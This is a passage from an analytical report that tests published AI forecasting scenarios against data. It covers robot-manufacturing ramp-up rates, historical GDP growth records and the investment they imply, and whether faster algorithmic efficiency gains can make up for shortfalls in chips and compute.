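Wartime production records overstate how fast an industry starting from nothing can grow. The US entered the 1940s with idle factories and about 15 per cent of its workers unemployed, and car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft. Much of the growth came from moving existing resources to new products, which an economy can do only once.

Car manufacturers could switch to making robots by the same method. Todd assumes that the world makes 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots instead, manufacturers would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it possible in under five years.

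Measuring by floor area instead of weight gives a much smaller number. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 cars in a car plant. On that basis, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Their estimate comes mainly from the production target of one early factory, Agility's RoboFab, so later plants may make many more robots per square foot. But weight is a poor guide to manufacturing effort, because a robot has many more precision joints per kilogram than a car.

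To go from 200,000 robots a year to a billion in Todd's five years, output would also have to rise 5.5-fold every year, faster than wartime synthetic rubber production grew. One reader of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that superintelligent AI could raise output to a billion robots a year in about a year, a 5,000-fold increase that no manufacturing record supports.

Todd expects the expansion to take much longer without converted car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

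### Limits that robots would remove, and limits that would remain

Robot production could grow faster than past ramp-ups did, because demand or labour often limited them. Smartphone sales levelled off when most people who wanted a phone had one. Robots that could do any manual job would have a much larger market, and they could staff their own factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 25 plants the size of Tesla's in Shanghai. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Humans could fill that many jobs, so labour shouldn't limit production in the early years.

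Demand didn't limit wartime production either, since governments would buy every tank and ship they could get. Even so, the fastest wartime industries grew only four- or fivefold a year. Robots would prevent the shortages of skilled workers that affected some of those industries, but production would still have to wait for equipment, materials and buildings.

Reliability problems may also slow the start of a ramp-up. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company whose machines worked well but had not spread everywhere six years later, and suggests that maintenance, repairs and thin margins held them back. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* recalls General Motors' attempt in the 1980s to run a factory without people. The robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the plant.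 Better AI should solve the recognition problem, but many mechanical faults appear only after machines have worked for months, and an AI designing robots would also need some of that experience.

Machine tools, which cut and grind metal parts, could limit growth for longer. Reducer makers can expand only as fast as they obtain precision grinders, and grinder makers need precise parts too. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and their factories don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese manufacturers to expand supply quickly, as they did for solar panels and batteries.

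Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AIs to find new deposits and send robots to mine the seabed. Both arguments concern how much metal exists, but a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. This delay would matter little at first, since 12 million humanoids weigh about a million tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the weight of the cars made in a year. Mining could become the binding constraint once robots were adding factories, power plants and vehicles on the scale of today's whole economy.

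### A million robots a month in 2028

In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Whether that is fast depends on what counts as a robot. Manufacturers already make about 4 million drones and wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. In the slowdown ending, a similar total includes humanoids, self-driving vehicles and new assembly-line equipment, so an auditor can't apply the limits on humanoid parts to all of it.

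If most of the million robots were humanoids, production would have to grow 60-fold within a year, from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027. If production grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did in wartime, the 60-fold increase would take 2.7 years, until the autumn of 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligent managers to convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War, which would cut 2.7 years to about six months. The date fits that assumption, but they call the fivefold speed-up a guess and say they are very uncertain. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times as fast. If the speed only doubled, the expansion would take 16 months and output would reach a million a month in spring 2029.

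A fivefold speed-up looks too high for the physical work. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, so the scenario requires similar jobs to take about two months. AI could reduce delays by tracking every supplier and instructing every worker, as Kokotajlo and colleagues describe. But the factories would still need new equipment, and its makers would be receiving orders from all of them at once. A million humanoids a month by the end of 2028 is therefore implausible. It could happen around 2030 if AI can direct the work by early 2028, and correspondingly later if such AI arrives later.

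The next stage of the race ending is harder to defend. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the robot economy fills all its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If production started 2029 at a million robots a month and doubled in a year, factories would make about 17 million robots in 2029. If production doubled every three months, they would make about 65 million, which is still fewer than the number of cars the world makes in a year. To fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030, the robot economy would have to grow far faster than the scenario's own rate of about one doubling a year.

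## Growth records: the economic expansion a scenario implies

A robot economy that doubled every year would eventually make total output grow faster than it ever has. Scenario writers rarely give a rate for that growth. *AI 2027* describes gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, as "ballooning" at the end of 2027 and its growth as "stratospheric" in 2028, but neither passage gives a rate. An auditor has to derive one from other quantities in the scenario and compare it with past growth.

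### From a story to a growth rate

If output goes from Y₀ to Y₁ in T years, the yearly growth rate is

g = (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1/T) − 1

and output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years and rises almost 14-fold in a decade. At 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years.

Economists usually call growth "explosive" when it reaches 30 per cent a year or more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year as explosive only if world output is 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from a slump.

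Many scenarios give growth for only one part of the economy, and the auditor has to weight it by that part's share of output. Suppose robots and their factories make up 1 per cent of output and double every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. Total growth is 3 per cent in the first year and takes about five and a half years to reach 30 per cent. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy starts up in 2028, so it can't explain stratospheric growth that year. Most of the growth would have to come from AI doing office work and research.

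The revenue a scenario requires can also be converted into a rate of economic growth. The data centres in the Europe 2031 scenario would need about $7.6 trillion of revenue a year by the start of 2031, compared with roughly $225 billion now. World output is around $120 trillion. Even if none of the extra revenue replaced other spending, it would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, so the scenario can happen without explosive growth.

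### The fastest growth on record

| Economy | Period | Growth a year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1950–1973 | about 5% | Postwar rebuilding and catch-up |
| World | 2021 | 6.1% | Rebound from the pandemic |
| US | 1941–1943 | about 18% | War production |
| US | 1999 | 4.7% | Dot-com boom |
| China | Sustained | about 10% | Catch-up |
| China | Best years | about 15% | Catch-up |
| Guyana | 2022 | 62.4% | New oil fields |
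| Macau | 2023 | 80.5% | Reopening after the pandemic |

World growth is the closest comparison for a global scenario, because the world can't import machines or workers from elsewhere. Global Finance's *Countries with Lowest GDP Growth 2022* cites International Monetary Fund figures of a 3 per cent fall in 2020 and a 6.1 per cent rise in 2021. Output in 2021 was only 2.9 per cent above its 2019 level, so the postwar average of about 5 per cent is a better benchmark than the 2021 figure. Explosive growth would be six times as fast as that average.

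China's record shows how quickly a large country can build factories, cities and power plants. The table's two figures for China come from Erdil and Besiroglu. But China was adopting technology that richer countries already had and moving farm workers into industry. A country at the technological frontier can do neither, unless AI invents the technology and robots supply the workers.

The US was at the frontier in the early 1940s, when its official accounts show growth of about 18 per cent a year for three years. But it also had the idle factories and unemployed workers that made wartime ramp-ups so fast. The dot-com boom is a closer parallel to an investment boom in new technology, and growth then peaked at 4.7 per cent, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute.

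Small economies can grow much faster. According to S&P Global's *The world's fastest growing economy* (2023), oil and gas rose from 0.2 per cent of Guyana's GDP in 2015 to 57.3 per cent in 2022. The CIA's *Country Comparisons* gives another 33 per cent of growth for 2023, so Guyana's output more than doubled in two years. The world as a whole couldn't grow this way, because Guyana relied on foreign companies to bring the equipment and foreign customers to buy the oil. Macau's growth of 80.5 per cent is even less comparable, because its output in 2023 was still below its 2019 level. Of the 220 entries in the CIA's list, which uses the latest year available for each, only Macau, Guyana and the Falkland Islands exceed 12 per cent.

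### How much the economy would have to invest

Let k be the capital-output ratio, the value of an economy's buildings and equipment divided by its yearly output. If k stays constant, capital has to grow as fast as output, so

net investment share = g × k

Rich countries have capital worth around three times their annual output. At that ratio, growth of 2 per cent a year requires net investment, which is investment beyond replacing worn-out capital, of 6 per cent of output. Growth of 30 per cent would require 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of the capital also wore out each year, replacing it would take another 15 per cent of output, and total investment would exceed output. For China's 10 per cent growth, the same calculation gives 30 per cent for net investment plus 15 per cent for replacement. The total of 45 per cent is close to the 40 per cent or more of GDP that China invested.

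| Capital-output ratio | 10% growth | 30% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 90% | 300% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 200% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 50% |

Capital that pays back quickly has a low ratio of capital to annual output, so fast growth needs much less investment. Forethought's figures for US manufacturing give a ratio of about 2.1. If AI made that capital two to four times as productive, as Forethought expects, 30 per cent annual growth would need net investment of 16 to 31 per cent of output.

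Capital that wears out quickly works against this. If a share d of the capital wears out each year, total investment as a share of output is (g + d) × k. Data centres that only just pass the payback test earn $500 billion of revenue a year per $1 trillion invested, so k is 2, and they lose a fifth of their value each year. An economy growing 30 per cent a year on such capital would have to invest (0.30 + 0.20) × 2, or 100 per cent of its output. AI could drive explosive growth only if its customers gained far more from it than they paid. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a Federal Reserve note by Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), makes the related point that each generation of AI equipment is cheaper and more powerful, but companies benefit only if they keep buying the latest one.

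The check also casts doubt on the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In it, US GDP grows 15.4 per cent in the year to 2030, when the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. If the capital stock starts at three times annual output, it would have to grow by about two years' worth of mid-2026 output in three and a half years, while the economy produces about four years' worth. Net investment would average half of output, far above China's share. Foreign lenders and cheaper equipment could cover part of this, but the model doesn't include saving decisions, so it doesn't test whether anyone would supply the money.

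US resources are already stretched at a much lower level of investment. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Prices for computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at a 13.1 per cent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

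### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu extend the argument about self-multiplying robots to all work: if AI could do any job, companies could reinvest their output in AI workers, who would produce more output. In the review's first model, this loop makes growth accelerate, because new ideas are useful to everyone at once. Suppose output rises in proportion to inputs to the power β, and let r be the return to research, which measures how strongly extra research effort improves technology. Growth accelerates if

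β + r > 1

Evidence from the US puts r at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. If doubling the number of factories and workers doubled output, β would be 1.

The second model does not depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI as efficient as a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker on 2023 hardware, assuming the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. An economy that saved 20 per cent of its output could then grow by 30 per cent a year. In the investment check, this corresponds to cheap AI workers reducing the capital-output ratio to about two-thirds. The result is very sensitive to the brain estimate. At 10^16 operations a second, a worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. Cheaper hardware could close that gap in a decade or so, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

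The third argument is about a one-off jump. Suppose people still have to do a share f of all tasks, while AI does the rest in unlimited quantities. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With f at 10 per cent and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With less favourable values, 25 per cent and one-third, it rises eightfold. An eightfold rise takes about eight years at 30 per cent a year, so growth would be explosive only if automation happened that fast.

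The supply of chips would limit AI labour in 2028. On the lower brain estimate, one H100e does about as much computing as one brain. Dean's projection for the end of 2027 is 100 million H100e, which could do the work of about 175 million full-time employees if they ran day and night at 40 per cent of capacity. Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that office and professional work makes up about 60 per cent of US tasks, or roughly 100 million jobs. If every AI chip in the world were used for those jobs and σ were 0.5, US output would rise by about a third if the displaced workers stayed idle, and would double if they all moved into the remaining jobs. A single year of 30 per cent growth in the US could therefore use most of the world's chips, leaving few for the AI research central to *AI 2027*. AI that needed less computation than a brain would ease this limit.

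### Bottlenecks, regulation and measurement

The most serious objection is that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back everything that depends on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a weak-links model to US history. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their model puts output 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. In the model's fastest case, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by then, because automation will come earlier.

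Other economists doubt that AI will reach most tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. The paper itself predicts that human checking of AI's work will be the last bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bottlenecks delay growth and then concentrate it. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and automating the next 40 per cent multiplies it by another 25. Both sides should therefore expect slow growth in the early years, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. The combined 100-fold rise over 40 years is 12 per cent a year, which is faster than China's sustained growth but not explosive. Many of the remaining tasks are physical,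 and robots are difficult to scale up, which supports the case for a slow transition.

Regulation could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think blocking it would take lasting worldwide cooperation, and note that England failed to stop its industrial machinery and skilled workers from going abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s. But governments could slow growth without banning AI. A rule that people must supervise AI in hospitals and courts would keep those tasks as bottlenecks.

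On whether physical investment is too slow for explosive growth, the review argues that 30 per cent growth is only double the rate in China's best years. That comparison is too generous, because explosive growth would have to last for years to transform the economy, and the rate China sustained was 10 per cent. At a constant capital-output ratio, tripling that rate requires tripling the share of output that goes into net investment.

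GDP could also miss some of the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it would miss much, citing an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a gap, which is that industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Factories could therefore multiply while measured GDP grew much less. An auditor should test claims about factories using physical measures such as tonnes and gigawatts, and use growth records only for claims about GDP.

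Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, provided AI can do nearly all human work. Their models show that such growth is possible under stated assumptions, but every model here applies relationships seen in slow-growing economies to conditions nobody has observed.

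### What AI has added to growth so far

Building data centres raises GDP straight away, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Any productivity gains from using AI come later. Most figures for AI's contribution to growth cover only the construction and equipment.

Even those figures vary widely because of imports. An imported server counts as investment, which adds to GDP, and as an import, which subtracts the same amount. The Richmond Fed credits AI investment with nearly 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, before subtracting imports. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon, quoted by Fortune (2026), attributes 0.3 percentage points of 2.5 per cent growth in the first three quarters of that year to AI-related sectors. Goldman Sachs subtracts imports and puts the contribution for 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic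 Growth Last Year*.

AI investment contributed more to growth in early 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. The result for the first quarter was 0.73 percentage points, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent.

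US growth reached 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4 per cent rate (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds, on revised data, that AI imports subtracted about as much from growth as spending on computers and software added. The calculation doesn't cover the construction of data centres and power stations. Baker adds that AI has also raised consumer spending by lifting share prices, an effect that would reverse if the shares fell.

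Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, that spending would stop adding to growth. A construction boom therefore can't lead to explosive growth unless the AI also makes the economy more productive.

National figures show no clear sign of that yet. Soto and colleagues compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but each group's trend has changed little over time. Experiments find gains on single tasks, but speeding up one step does little for a firm if another step holds it back. Earlier technologies also took years to show up in productivity data. The lack of a clear sign so far is therefore only weak evidence against a scenario set in 2028 or later.

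### Historical records as evidence

No growth record is a physical limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the growth rate has risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era. Anyone in 1700 who treated past growth as a ceiling would have ruled out the industrial economy. The obvious physical limits are also some way off. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's habitable land, so even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, the economy could grow at 30 per cent a year for about 16 years before habitable land ran out.

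Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even though electricity, cars and computers transformed daily life, but still calls an acceleration "distinctly possible". Anyone proposing a scenario with much faster growth has to explain what is different this time. A good answer is that companies can buy labour like machinery, but this applies only from the date when AI and robots can do most jobs.

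Expert forecasts add less to this evidence than their number suggests, because they may partly repeat the historical record. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts and others, the median forecast for US growth by 2030 is 2.5 per cent, and experts expect around 4 per cent if AI advances rapidly. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports the researchers' concern that respondents relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

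By these tests, explosive growth in 2028 is implausible. *AI 2027* would need almost all the world's AI chips to serve customers at once, or tens of millions of office workers to change jobs within months. Explosive growth in the 2030s is possible if robots can do most physical work by then and new capital pays for itself within about a year.

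## Efficiency measurements: how software progress can bypass a physical audit

Explosive growth in 2028 would take nearly all the world's AI chips, partly because each AI worker would need about as much computation as a human brain. Better software could reduce the computation each worker needs. A scenario can therefore fail an audit of its chips or power and still be right about what its AI systems can do.

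### Effective compute

Forecasters combine chips and software in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a given capability takes than it did in a base year. The two are multiplied because gains in hardware and algorithms compound, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observes.

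Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor G in T years, and physical compute grows by a factor p each year. Software then has to improve each year by

s = G^(1/T) / p

A scenario that requires 1,000 times as much effective compute in three years requires effective compute to grow tenfold each year. If physical compute triples each year, software has to supply the remaining annual factor of 3.3.

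| Physical growth a year | Software growth needed a year |
|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3× |
| 2.5× | 4× |
| 2× | 5× |
| 1.25× | 8× |
| None | 10× |

The computing power of chips sold worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year, but a leading company can increase its own computing power faster by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing. Once their share stops rising, their growth will depend on total chip production.

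Software progress also shortens the delay that a chip shortage causes. The memory shortage that could leave *AI 2027* with 88 million H100e instead of 100 million would delay its chip supply by about three months. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would make up for the missing chips in ln(100/88) / ln 6 years, or just under four weeks.

Software progress can bypass the audit only for quantities used as proxies for capability, such as the size of a training run or the number of AI copies a company can run. If a scenario includes a 100 GW cluster or a million robots a month, they still have to be built, however good the software is.

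### How fast software improves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training computation for a given capability falls. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares one training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

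That result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give fivefold and fourfold improvement. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, but Ho and colleagues distrust that figure because they can't explain it. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of ninefold. Over three years, fourfold and ninefold annual growth compound to 64-fold and 729-fold, a much wider gap than any disagreement about chip supply.

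Prices have fallen faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of reaching 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

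This 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the formula for s. It measures the cost of running a finished model, so it also reflects cheaper hardware, competition between companies and any losses that investors are covering. Dean expects computing per dollar to improve about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.4 leaves roughly ninefold for software, competition and subsidies together.

The rate also varies with the task and with time. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites rates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two sets of maths problems. All these figures are for matching a score that some model has already reached. Scenarios usually need capabilities that no model has yet, so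 the estimate from Ho and colleagues fits them better.

OpenAI published another measure in November 2026, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so this isn't a sevenfold acceleration in software progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI probably applied two years of delayed research and a stock of spare computing power at about the same time.

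Pretraining loss also does not measure what a model gains from later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

### Training runs far smaller than those in AI 2027

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital reports that some of these models set new performance records. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the operation count covers later training as well as pretraining.

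In Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 after 4 × 10^27 operations, and Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. These runs are at least 40 and 200 times the size of most of Anthropic's runs, respectively.

Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 for Claude Mythos. The next table shows how long software progress of sixfold a year would take to make up the difference from Agent-1.

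| Model | Training operations | Size of Agent-1's run in comparison | Software progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models | under 10^26 | over 40× | over 25 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov) | 3 × 10^26 | 13× | 17 months |
| Claude Mythos (Greenblatt) | 10^27 | 4× | 9 months |

Comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, gives a rough check on the rate of software progress. Dean puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, so most 2026 Claude models used at most five times as much. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 has about 520 times GPT-4's effective compute. If a 2026 Claude model is at least as capable as GPT-5, software must have contributed at least a factor of 100 in about four years, or 3.2-fold a year. This estimate isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same uncertain value of k.

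The chips and power for such a run are also easy to supply. At 30 per cent utilisation, about 26,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 150 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about a quarter as much as the original Colossus site. An auditor who assumed that every leading model needed a gigawatt cluster would have ruled out models that Anthropic has already released.

Other companies keep their figures secret, and their training runs are probably larger. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals.

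Small runs also make it easier for countries with fewer chips to follow the leaders. In Europe 2031, the US ends with about 12 times Europe's AI capacity. If both trained models in proportion to their capacity and used the same algorithms, sixfold software progress a year would let Europe match a given American model about 17 months later. The US would have better models by then, but a 17-month lag is a much smaller handicap than the twelvefold gap in gigawatts suggests.

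### The biological-anchors forecast

A forecaster can get the physical quantities right and still get the date wrong because of software progress. In her 2020 biological-anchors report, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a person, and estimated when AI developers would be able to afford it.

In a 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But it had expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year (1.3-fold), and they actually improved by about 200 per cent (threefold). Over five years, software improves 3.7-fold at the slower rate and 243-fold at the faster one, a 65-fold difference. If a capability needs a million times as much effective compute and physical compute triples every year, it arrives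 after ten years at the slower rate of software progress and a little over six at the faster one.

Alexander traces the error mainly to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the improvements for AlexNet's task, but many remained for frontier AI. Cotra had called algorithmic progress the least certain part of the forecast and rounded her estimate of it down.

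Alexander also credits an early critic, known as nostalgebraist, who argued that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. The critic's main example, hardware progress, turned out to be the wrong one, but the critic also listed software progress.

### Experiments also need chips

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage can slow software progress as well as training. Dean calls experimental compute an increasingly important bottleneck and has its share of the leading company's computing rise from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in late 2027. The next table multiplies those shares by the company's total computing and compares the result with the scenario's research speed-up.

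| Period in 2027 | Compute for experiments (million H100e) | Increase since 2026 | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.0 | 4× | 4× |
| Second quarter | 1.9 | 8× | 10× |
| Third quarter | 3.4 | 14× | 50× |
| Fourth quarter | 5.3 | 22× | 2,000× |

Until the middle of the year, experimental compute grows about as fast as research speeds up. By the fourth quarter, each unit of that compute has to produce about 90 times as much progress as it did in 2026. The chips alone can't explain this acceleration, though superhuman researchers might choose much better experiments.

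Anthropic's research could still be expensive even though its training runs are small. At the computing prices in Dean's 2026 budget, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $75 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the real price were three times Dean's, one such run would take about 2 per cent of that spending. The rest paid for serving customers, experiments and other work. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research, according to 凤凰网.

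If progress were proportional to experimental compute, halving the experiments would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to the square root of six, or 2.4-fold, which would be too little for the 1,000-fold example. But a company short of chips doesn't have to cut experiments. In Dean's 2026 breakdown, experiments take 6 per cent of its computing and customers take 28 per cent, so the company could double its experiments by moving six percentage points from customers to experiments, though it would lose some revenue.

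AI researchers could also get more from each experiment. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow only a little. This is still a forecast. When Epoch AI considered in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research, its answer was "Not yet".

### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, but many improvements don't. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves almost no compute at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A scenario with too few chips for large runs would therefore also lose some of its software gains. Ho and colleagues assumed that scale made no difference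 because they had too little data to test it.

Davidson thinks the problem is small for AI companies' own estimates, because the companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier, when training runs were nearly as large. Multi-year trends are more susceptible to the problem, because runs grew a lot over that time.

The Claude models suggest that developers can make large gains without training runs of 10^27 operations or more. But 10^26 operations is still several times the size of GPT-4's run, so these models are not evidence that a developer limited to much smaller runs could make the same progress.

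### Cheaper AI and total demand

Efficiency reduces the chips needed for a given task, but it may not reduce the number of chips companies want. When a service gets cheaper, customers often buy more of it, which economists call a rebound. Epoch AI finds that each year Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold and OpenAI's threefold, while the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold. If Anthropic spent its whole compute budget on tasks of a fixed difficulty, it could pay for about 50 times as many each year as the year before. In practice, companies also spend the savings on better models and harder tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled.

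Software progress is therefore a poor reason to lower a forecast of total power demand. It could raise demand by making more uses of AI worth paying for. Customers also compete with researchers for chips, so a boom in sales can slow the research that a scenario depends on.

The rebound isn't automatic, though. OpenAI's revenue has stalled even though AI prices have been falling for years. Companies can also keep chips for research, as Dean's leading company does when it cuts customers' share to 13 per cent. New hardware also helps. On Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. Stewart cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

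### The software gain as a residual

Better software can make up for missing chips, so a scenario writer can cover almost any physical shortfall by assuming faster software progress. An auditor can check that assumption by calculating the rate of software progress, s, as a residual (the part of the growth that physical compute doesn't explain) and comparing it with measured rates.

A residual of up to about fourfold a year has reasonable support, and ninefold is within the central estimates. A scenario with a residual above 20-fold relies on the high end of the Llama 3.1 results. No estimate from Ho and colleagues exceeds 50-fold.

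| Case | Software growth needed a year |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, before AGI | 3× |
| The 1,000-fold example | 3.3× |
| *Situational Awareness*, with a tenth of the planned chips in its 2030 cluster | 5.3× |
| *AI 2027*, first half of 2027 | about 2,200× |
| *Situational Awareness*, a decade of progress in one year | about 59,000× |

In the 5.3-fold case, software has four years from 2026 to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. That requires multiplying the threefold annual improvement Aschenbrenner already assumes by about 1.8. The resulting 5.3-fold annual improvement is below the central estimate of sixfold, so the scenario could fall far short of its 100-million-chip cluster and still reach the same effective compute on time.

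The two largest figures use threefold a year as the normal rate of efficiency improvement. In the first half of 2027, *AI 2027* speeds up research fourfold for one quarter and tenfold for the next, which fits three and a half years of progress into six months. Past measurements can't rule this out, because human researchers did nearly all the work that produced the measured progress. But a writer whose scenario needs such a rate has to show that AI can do the research by that date and that enough chips are available for the experiments.

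The auditor also has to define physical compute in a way that avoids counting utilisation twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. If physical compute already includes a rise in utilisation, counting that rise again as software progress would make the residual look easier to achieve than it is.

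## Retrospective scoring: how published AI scenarios have fared

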